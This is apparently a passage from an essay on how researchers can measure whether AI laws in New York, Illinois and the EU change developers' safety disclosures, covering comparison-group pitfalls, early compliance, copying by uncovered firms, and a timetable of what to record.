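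Some statistical methods get around the minimum by using many observations over time and making assumptions about how each company's figures vary. The closest thing to a published estimate in this field, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), takes this approach, but it measures the effect of access to a model, not of a rule. It compares the number of software vulnerabilities disclosed each month by firms in Project Glasswing, which had early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with the number disclosed by Chinese firms. Disclosures at the Glasswing firms rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, with a p-value of 0.002 on a test designed for small numbers of firms.

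The study checks for trends that had started earlier by pretending that access began a year before it did, and finds no effect at that false date. Researchers who study AI rules could copy this check, but they will find it harder to get as much data. The Glasswing firms had each been disclosing an average of 29 vulnerabilities a month, whereas a developer may revise its safety framework only once or twice a year.

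### Early starts and borrowed rules

A company may act well before a law takes effect. xAI had filed an EU training summary by late July 2026, before anyone could fine it for not having one. Such preparation is an effect of the law, but a before-and-after comparison includes it in the baseline.

Suppose the covered companies whose delay fell from 40 days to 15 had taken 60 days a year earlier and cut this to 40 to prepare for the law, while the other companies stayed at 50. Measured from the earlier year, the law's estimated effect is (15 − 60) − (42 − 50) = −37 days, more than twice the first estimate. Researchers can capture this early response by starting to measure before companies could expect the law, ideally before the bill was introduced. However, a longer period leaves more time for other things to change.

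Rules also affect companies they don't cover. A developer normally publishes one safety framework for the whole world, so a California or EU law can change what it publishes everywhere, and rivals may copy the change to keep up. Suppose five of the eight days by which the uncovered companies sped up came from copying. Without copying, they would have sped up by only three days, so the true effect on the covered companies was −25 + 3 = −22 days, not −17. If every uncovered company copied the new practice in full, even a very effective law would appear to have no effect.

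Comparing duties or models within the same company reduces some of these problems. A company's reputation and lawyers are the same for all its models, so they can't explain why it published a summary for one model and not another. Comparing older and newer models under the EU's rules is therefore probably a better basis for a study than any comparison between American states.

### What to record, and when

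Most of these studies depend on someone measuring companies' conduct before a date that is close. New York's law takes effect in less than four weeks. Companies replace their web pages without keeping the old ones, so a researcher who starts in 2028 may not be able to reconstruct what the companies were doing in 2026.

| Date | What changes | What to record before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New York's 72-hour deadline | Days from each incident to the report, and the number of reports |
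| 1 January 2027 | Illinois's duties begin, without audits | Days from each model's release to its safety report; the outside testers named in it |
| 2 August 2027 | The EU's duty reaches models from before August 2025 | The date on which each older model's summary first appears |
| 2028 | Illinois's audits begin | Breaches of commitments whose wording hasn't changed; the share of framework changes that companies don't disclose |

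Zhu calls the last of these the "silent revision rate" and has already published the documents needed to calculate it up to July 2026. Most of the others require only dated weekly copies of each company's safety pages. The exception is the delay in incident reports, which only the state offices that receive the reports can measure. Those offices could record the dates now and publish the average delays later without revealing what happened in any single case.

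Researchers should also write down in advance which outcome they will judge a rule by, and what result they would expect from an ineffective rule and from an unenforced one. With so few companies, researchers can easily measure many outcomes and report only the one that changed. If someone tests 20 outcomes that a rule didn't affect, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, on average one will seem to show that the rule worked.
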